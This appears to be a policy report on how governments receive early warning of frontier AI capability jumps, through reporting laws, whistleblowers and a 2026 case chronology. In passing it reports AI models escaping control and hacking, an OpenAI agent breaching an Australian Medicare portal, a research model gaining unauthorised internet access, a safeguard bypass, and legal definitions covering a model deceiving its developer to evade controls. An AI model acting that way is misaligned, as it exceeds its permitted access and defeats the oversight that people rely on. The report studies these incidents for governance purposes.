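The institute offers three remedies. The agencies could interpret "under development" to mean that companies should give access as soon as an internal model equals or beats the best they already have on the classified benchmarks. The president could make this access compulsory. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including benchmark scores and the computing power they use to run them.

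The first two depend on someone noticing when a model passes the company's previous best. If the benchmarks are classified, the company may not be able to run them itself, and the government can't run them on a model it hasn't heard about. The company could instead run an unclassified set of similar tasks on every important snapshot. If a snapshot set a record score, the government's testers would come in and run the classified version.

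If each of the five companies under agreement with CAISI set a new internal record every month, testers would have to run 60 tests a year, about two and a half times CAISI's rate so far. Most of these could be short automated tests on the company's own servers, with longer tests only for models far above the trend. Monthly reports from the companies would need far fewer staff, but the government would again have to trust the companies' figures.

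Compulsory access for testers would probably need an act of Congress to be secure, since a later president could cancel an executive order. The law could require a company to let testers in without requiring it to hold a licence or letting the testers stop it from using or releasing the model.

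## Confidential reports required by law, and protected insiders

Lawmakers have so far mostly required frontier developers to submit reports rather than give testers access. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, argues that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events, and that mandatory reports narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know. How much early warning a law provides depends heavily on whether companies must report new capabilities or only accidents, and whether it covers every leading model or only those trained with a great deal of computing power.

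### The 2023 order on training runs

The United States federal government briefly required companies to report training runs before they finished. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned or ongoing run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe their protections against theft and hand over the results of their safety tests.

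In September 2024 the department proposed that companies list each quarter the runs they planned for the next six months, then answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. Under the Defense Production Act, the answers would be confidential, and wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The White House said in January 2024 that it had compelled developers to report, but it gave no details of what they filed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

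Six months' notice of a training run is a long lead time. The test results could also have revealed a capability jump, though perhaps three months late. But by Kaplan's figures, the main threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have more duties.

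The most useful duty for early warning requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

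State officials therefore hear regularly about models that nobody outside the company can use. They may still miss a jump, because the summaries are about risk and don't have to include test scores. If a company's newest model was twice as good at hacking as the last but its safeguards had improved too, the company could truthfully report that risk was still low. METR made a similar judgment about Anthropic's July models, finding that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. An assessment finished at the start of a quarter could also be three months old when the summary arrives.

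Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
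- a model's deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A theft in which nobody gets hurt does not count in itself, even though it would give the thief the model's capabilities. A state official told a hearing in August that the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" either (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). LawAI thinks the legal position is far from clear. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California that month to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

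Companies submit both kinds of report through a confidential page at Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The law exempts the reports from the state's public records act, and the office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This protection could also stop a warning from reaching Washington. The law lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the summaries, so an official in Sacramento could read about a worrying undisclosed model and have no clear authority to tell CAISI.

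**Coverage.** The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and 4 × 10^25 to improve exceeds the threshold. The law encourages but does not require incident reports for models below the threshold. The revenue test creates another gap. Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell, so it presumably earns too little to have to send the state any summaries. It would have to report incidents if it trained a large enough model, but the law sets fines only for developers that meet the revenue test. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions, and any change would then require legislation.

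**Enforcement.** SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

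The public knows almost nothing about what companies have filed. Beginning in January 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymous, combined information each year, but only about incidents, so outsiders may never learn whether the internal-use summaries arrived or were any good. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach of trusting companies to manage risks while giving officials the means to check. They also say California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

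The federal government has begun to challenge state AI laws, though it did not start with SB 53. The Department of Justice set up a team for this work in January (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first time the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since a presidential order against such laws. Colorado's law is about discrimination by AI systems, so the case is a poor guide to what will happen to SB 53.

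### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is used to keeping their information confidential. Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires companies to disclose anything specific to the automation of AI research, and that companies can keep most of their capability data private.

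The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and applies earlier in a model's life. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidance expects companies to estimate this before a large training run begins. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. It can learn from such a notice that a model is coming, but little about how capable the model will be.

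The details come later, under a code of practice that most leading developers, but not Meta, have signed. Signatories give the AI Office a confidential report on a model's capabilities and test results by the day they put it on the European market. In some cases they can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 working days later. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and serious security breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five days.

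These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If reporting a jump costs the company $400 million, as in the earlier example, a fine of that size would deter it from hiding the jump if the chance of discovery were above 27 percent.

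The act is weak on internal use because it regulates models that companies place on the market. It probably doesn't cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would turn SB 53's main duties into federal law and make them stricter. Companies would send the Commerce Department summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Theft of weights or loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

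The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months, cover internal use, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. This would let officials act on a warning, but it would also give a company more to lose by giving one.

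The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and lets officials raise it but not lower it, which is the wrong direction if developers keep getting more capability from each operation. The duty to send internal-use summaries applies only to companies with both $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue over three years, so a rich developer with nothing to sell would again be exempt. The bill would also override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law where they overlap with it. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

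Despite its name, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is closer to an early-warning law. A developer would have seven days to report that a model had capabilities that could seriously help people attack important software or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also have to report a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and any near miss that only luck kept from becoming a serious incident. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover and could do so by capability, so it could include a model trained with little compute that its developer never planned to release.

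Some of the bill's wording would allow jumps to go unreported. The clause on AI research applies only if a model has shown the ability "when unprompted", but models usually do research because someone has asked them to. Reporting also depends on whether a model has a dangerous ability, not on how much stronger that ability is than in the previous model. Leading models can already find and exploit software flaws, so a company might report each new model in the same words. The department could solve this by using its power under the bill to add large gains over earlier models to the list by regulation.

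Moran's bill addresses several of the fears that keep companies from reporting. Sending a report would not waive a company's right to withhold its lawyers' advice from others, a protection that banks already have but AI developers lack. The government could not use the report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except over the reporting duty itself, and private litigants could not use it in court. An FTC lawyer, for example, would have to find the facts some other way. But officials could use the report to prevent a threat to national security, presumably including by restricting exports of the model. A company might therefore still expect a report to delay its launch.

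Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under it the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding some state laws. Having to persuade a judge makes reporting duties more important, because officials would need good evidence early.

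Under the America First Policy Institute's option, monthly reports on undisclosed models would also inform the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI of weaknesses in the models and in the systems that run them. Regular scores would let officials spot a jump above the company's own trend, which a single report cannot show.

The table compares these duties in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company finds that a model has a dangerous new ability but nothing has gone wrong. In the second, it trains a leading model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The last column gives the largest fine for hiding a reportable matter for 60 days, counted as one violation.

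| Duty | Must it report the new ability? | Is the smaller model covered? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | Through test results, about quarterly | No | $10,000, or prison |
| SB 53 | Only if a risk assessment mentions it | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not as an incident | No | $1 million the first time |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, by launch | Yes | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
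| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Only if a risk assessment mentions it | No | $60 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, within 7 days | If officials choose to cover it | $120 million |
| Monthly reports (proposal) | Yes, if the benchmarks test for it | Yes | None specified |

IFP supports the reporting duties in both bills but would leave the reporting of capability data voluntary. Voluntary reports might be enough for following general trends in AI, but they are a poor basis for early warning because a company is least likely to volunteer a score when it could delay a launch.

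### Employees as a check

A company's staff may know that its report is false or incomplete. Suppose 50 people know about a jump that their company has hidden, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling a regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If only ten of the 50 have legal protection and the rest keep quiet, the company's chance of getting caught falls to about 10 percent. The true figures could be higher or lower because colleagues influence one another, but the number of people the law protects has a large effect on that chance.

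SB 53's special protections cover few people, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trained the new model and saw its scores may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Lawfare calls the protections robust, and they are for the employees who qualify. A company can't use a contract to stop these employees from speaking to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If a worker shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules are partly a response to the backlash OpenAI faced in May 2024 for pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

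To be protected, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Someone who reports only that a new model is surprisingly capable has no protection under these rules. Federal trade secrets law has a similar gap, since it protects people who confidentially tell officials a secret only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

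SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers all of a frontier developer's models, however much compute was used to train them, while the reporting duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model that the company had no duty to report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to many more people, including contractors. It would cover reports of legal violations, of weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond to dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it was slow to decide, go to court. The bill would give more help to an engineer who knew her company was ignoring a dangerous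 jump in capability than to one who simply thought the government should know about a new model.

Some employees speak out without special protection. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. IFP found some evidence for the first claim but noted that the letter gave no specific justification for either.

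The letter is hard to interpret as a warning. The number of signatures suggests that people close to the work were worried, but it doesn't show what had changed or at which company. Signing a public letter is also much safer than making a confidential disclosure, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of employees for holding an opinion.

### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

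The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, responded by inviting confidential reports, but few pilots trusted it with their reports. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting them, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills out a form describing what happened and writes their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and send back the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Anonymous versions go into a public database.

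The stamped strip also earns the reporter limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if

- they broke the rule by accident, not deliberately
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not show them to be unqualified
- they had no other violation in the past five years
- they filed within ten days

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

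The system has taken in more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. The reports have well-known biases. Pilots have licences to protect, so they file far more than other workers, and they have most reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed their mistake. NASA does not verify most reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard gives only a minimum for how often it happened.

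An AI version could also give the reports to a body with no power over the people who send them, perhaps a national laboratory that already handles secrets. But pilots feared the regulator, while AI workers mostly fear their employers, so a regulator's promise of leniency would not protect an engineer from losing her job. It could still be valuable to her company. The government might offer companies the same kind of bargain that pilots get, with no penalty for a late or mistaken report if the company corrects it within ten days of discovering the problem and did not deliberately conceal anything.

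Removing names would also protect an AI worker less than it protects a pilot, for the same reason that contacts in an AI survey would be hard to keep anonymous. The laboratory would have to keep the technical details to itself and tell CAISI only which questions to ask. It should also keep the reporter's contact details for longer than NASA does, since a single report about a model may need several rounds of questions.

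### Burden, leaks and grudges

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge", because companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. This is a good objection to long reports, but a weaker one to a short form listing the latest scores on agreed tests, which the company already has. In a month when no score has changed, the company could write one line. Outside audits cost much more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to both the audits and the data-sharing in a draft of the federal legislation.

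Duplicate reporting is a more serious burden. A company could soon have to report the same incident within 15 days in California, within 72 hours in New York and by other deadlines in Europe. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the emergency office accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of its own.

Every extra recipient of a confidential report could leak it. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general ask for copies of incident reports and internal-use summaries. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Elected officials have a good claim to know that a dangerous model exists, but they rarely need to know how the company built it. The department could send them a short notice and leave test logs and training details on the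 company's own computers, where department staff could inspect them.

Employees may also report out of anger, or because they oppose AI development altogether. Their reports may still be true, and someone with a grudge may be the only person willing to make one. The regulator can check a report against the company's test records, which would confirm or refute most claims about a model's capability within days. Without a right to see those records, it would have to choose between the employee's word and the company's.

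## What governments were told, and when, in 2026

In 2026, no federal law required Anthropic or OpenAI to warn the US government about their strongest models, but both companies did so before several launches. They have published some of the dates when they began using and releasing these models, but most of the evidence on when officials heard about them comes from unnamed sources.

### Claude Mythos in the spring

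Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, according to Anthropic's system card. The company did not officially announce the model until 7 April, 42 days later. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could look for flaws in their own software.

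Officials heard about it during those 42 days, but the exact date is unknown. On 29 March, nine days before the announcement, Axios reported, without naming its sources, that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. On 10 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would mean at least 28 days' notice. She attributes this to Axios, but its March story gives no starting date, so only the nine days' notice is reasonably certain.

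The public learned of the model in March too, because Fortune obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post about it. Officials may have known about the model a few weeks before the public did, or only a few days before.

An unnamed company official said that the briefings covered the model's offensive and defensive uses and included staff from CISA and CAISI (Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*). At least one part of the government was ready to act on the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their systems.

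CISA was much slower to benefit. Two weeks after the announcement it still couldn't use the model, two sources told Curi, even though its job is to help protect banks and power plants. Curi also reported that the NSA was already using the model, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. CISA got full access only about a week before a June story by Defense One (2026), or seven to eleven weeks after the announcement. Even then, a US official said, the White House had not given it clear guidance on how to use the model. In The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos spooks DC* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". Another month's notice would have helped CISA little if it had spent that month waiting for access.

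Anthropic's partners did more with the time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to R&D World (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Anthropic released a version for general use on 9 June, so restricting access had given defenders 63 days, about seven times the notice that officials are known to have had. Defenders had a lot to fix in that time because the model was much better at exploiting flaws, a jump that Epoch AI put at about seven months ahead of trend.

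### What Britain and the European Union received

Anthropic says in its system card that government organisations tested Mythos Preview but doesn't name them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was probably one, since it published its own results soon after the announcement, but it doesn't say when it first got access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

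By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions, but the newer one also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. British officials could therefore see the model improving while the public still had no access to it.

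The European Commission received information from Anthropic long before it got access. A spokesman said on 17 April that the Commission was in discussion with the company about models not yet available in the EU (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). The economy commissioner told reporters that Commission staff had received a briefing on technical details by 4 May (Reuters, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, 2026). These statements show that the Commission, which includes the AI Office, heard from the company, but they don't show that it had its own test results, as Britain did.

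At the end of May Anthropic agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). American export controls then delayed access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). In September, five months after the first announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

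ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the Commission had said it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. The Commission has not said whether those powers led to ENISA's access. The companies' willingness to share their models probably mattered too, because OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model before the powers took effect (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

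### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, for the public. The US government and UK AISI had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

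The warning that led the government to act came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent and that he did so that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

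The next day at 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

The government acted within a day and a half of hearing from Jassy, but the model had already been public for two days when he called. The information also reached Bessent partly by luck, because Jassy had a call with the White House that day.

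**The administration's reasons.** Lutnick's letter said military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level. If that was right, even a partial bypass was more serious in Fable 5 than it would have been in a weaker model.

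David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused the administration's request, and senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Officials already distrusted the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the administration's approved list of 111 foreign and domestic partners. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off such a company when asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

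Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws and that the letter gave no details of the threat. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Lawyers doubted that export law covered a model that foreigners use over the internet without receiving a copy. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require it (S&P Global).

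CAISI apparently had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, but more on the decision to lift them. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and according to a US official, CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first fixes before agencies gradually approved later ones (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). The Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

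If CAISI also thought that of the old safeguards, the emergency looks smaller than it did on 12 June, though the statement is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. The warning was also about safeguards, not a new jump in capability. Officials had known about the model's capability for weeks, but they and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now developing one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

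### Whether the controls made companies warier

Axios guessed that the controls might make companies wary of showing their best models, and what the companies did over the summer tests that guess.

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government before launch, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. One venture capitalist called the prospect of government delays "hugely bearish" for AI companies (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

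But OpenAI also had a reason to cooperate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to a person familiar with the meeting (The Information). Two weeks later Curi reported that the restrictions were over. A White House official said that OpenAI had never needed permission and that companies decided when to release their models.

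Anthropic responded on 30 June by promising the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. The promise was hardly voluntary, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on future releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Still, in August Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and OpenAI gave notice about Astra.

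The controls therefore seem to have made companies more cautious about launching without the White House's agreement. There is no public sign that companies told officials less, but a company that kept a strong model internal and said nothing would leave no such sign. To check for this, the government would need to know when staff at each company first used each model, and whether the delay between that first use and the government hearing about the model has grown since June.

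### An Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government wasn't told until September, two to four months later. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

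A prompt report would have let Australia check the portal and look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It would also have shown officials what an AI agent could do to a real government system, which they might not have learned from a benchmark score. That information was out of date once OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A legal deadline might not have helped. California's 15-day reporting deadline, for example, starts when the company discovers an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach in June, it waited far too long to report it. If it did not find the breach until September, its main failure was in monitoring, and a shorter reporting deadline would have changed little. Even if a company reported promptly to California, a foreign government would still depend on the company or on American officials to pass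 the news on.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company resumed on 1 October and gave these dates in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

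A pause like this is informative because it is expensive. If it left 100,000 processors idle for 11 days, it cost about $53 million at the earlier assumption of $2 per processor per hour. OpenAI may have used the processors for other work, so the cost could be much lower. But a company would be unlikely to interrupt its most important training for even a few days over a problem it thought trivial. A regulator that learned of a pause on the first day would know to ask what had happened, even if the company said nothing about the model. A cloud supplier might also notice an unexpected drop in use.

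It is unclear whether US officials knew about the pause while it lasted. OpenAI's leaders and President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September, two days before the pause ended. If OpenAI had not yet told the government, officials were agreeing on safety controls with the company without knowing that it had just stopped its own training over a safety failure.

### Lead times compared

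The table shows the time from the date officials are known to have heard to the first release or spread outside the company. A negative number means they heard afterwards. GPT-5.6 appears twice because its restricted release came well before its general one.

| Case | Channel | When officials heard | Release or spread | Lead time | Evidence for the date they heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, United States | Private briefings | By 29 March | 7 April | At least 9 days | Unnamed sources |
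| Mythos Preview, UK AISI | Testing | Unknown | 7 April | Unknown | Published results give no access date |
| Mythos Preview, European Commission | Company briefings | By 17 April | 7 April | No confirmed advance notice | Public statements |
| Fable 5 launch, United States | Company notice and testing | Weeks before | 9 June | Weeks | Company statement and an unnamed source |
| Fable 5 safeguards, United States | Call from Amazon | 11 June | 9 June | −2 days | Unnamed sources |
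| GPT-5.6, restricted release | Company preview | By 24 June | Late June | At least a day | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-5.6, general release | Company preview | By 24 June | After restrictions ended, about 8 July | About 2 weeks | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary notice | By 7 August | 3 September | At least 27 days | Public announcement |
| Medicare portal, Australia | Notice after the incident | September | June | −63 to −121 days | Press report |
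| OpenAI's September pause | None confirmed | Unknown | By 20 September | Unknown | None |

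## Combining the channels and acting on a warning

In 2026, the US government learned about jumps in AI capability mostly from companies. When Amazon called about Fable 5, officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the problem was. An agency with several channels can check a warning from one against the others, but it also needs to know how much to trust the warning and how it will respond.

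### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a capability jump occurs in 10 percent of quarters. A channel catches 80 percent of jumps but also raises a false alarm in 20 percent of the other quarters. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) In 100 quarters there are 10 jumps, of which the channel catches 8, and 90 other quarters, in which it gives 18 false alarms. Only 8 of its 26 alarms are real, so one alarm means a 31 percent chance of a jump:

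0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

Now add another channel that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. Both catch the same jump 64 percent of the time, and both give a false alarm in only 4 percent of ordinary quarters. If they agree, the chance of a jump is

0.10 × 0.64 / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 64%

But if both channels repeat the same company source, the extra alarm adds no information and the chance is still 31 percent.

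| What the agency hears | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 31% |
| Two alarms from the same company source | 31% |
| Two alarms, where one channel copies the other half the time | 40% |
| Two independent alarms | 64% |
| Three independent alarms | 88% |
| One alarm, while an independent channel is quiet | 10% |

The agency should therefore trace each warning to its origin before counting it as separate evidence. A company might brief the White House, file a summary in California and show its results to METR's staff, all based on one test run. If someone misconfigured that test, as happened with Astra's health benchmark, all three will receive the same error. A cloud supplier's record of a surprisingly large order, a test run by the government and an engineer's account of her own work are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

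Several channels can also fail at the same time. A company that hides a jump will keep it out of its briefings, its filings and the answers of any employees it nominates for a survey, so the agency needs at least one source that the company doesn't control.

If the agency waits for two channels to agree, it catches only 64 percent of jumps. Acting on either one catches 96 percent but brings false alarms in 36 percent of ordinary quarters. The sensible compromise is to start checking after any alarm and save expensive responses for alarms that a second source confirms. An agency with only one channel can improve it instead. Cutting the channel's false alarm rate from 20 percent to 5 percent also raises the chance that an alarm is real to 64 percent, and the channel still catches 80 percent of jumps.

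### From report to response

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrows a procedure from computer security, where people who find a software flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. Finders, such as a developer's own testers, report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, such as CISA or a company that makes DNA. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, extends the idea to models that companies use only internally. An early-warning agency could follow the same procedure in five steps.

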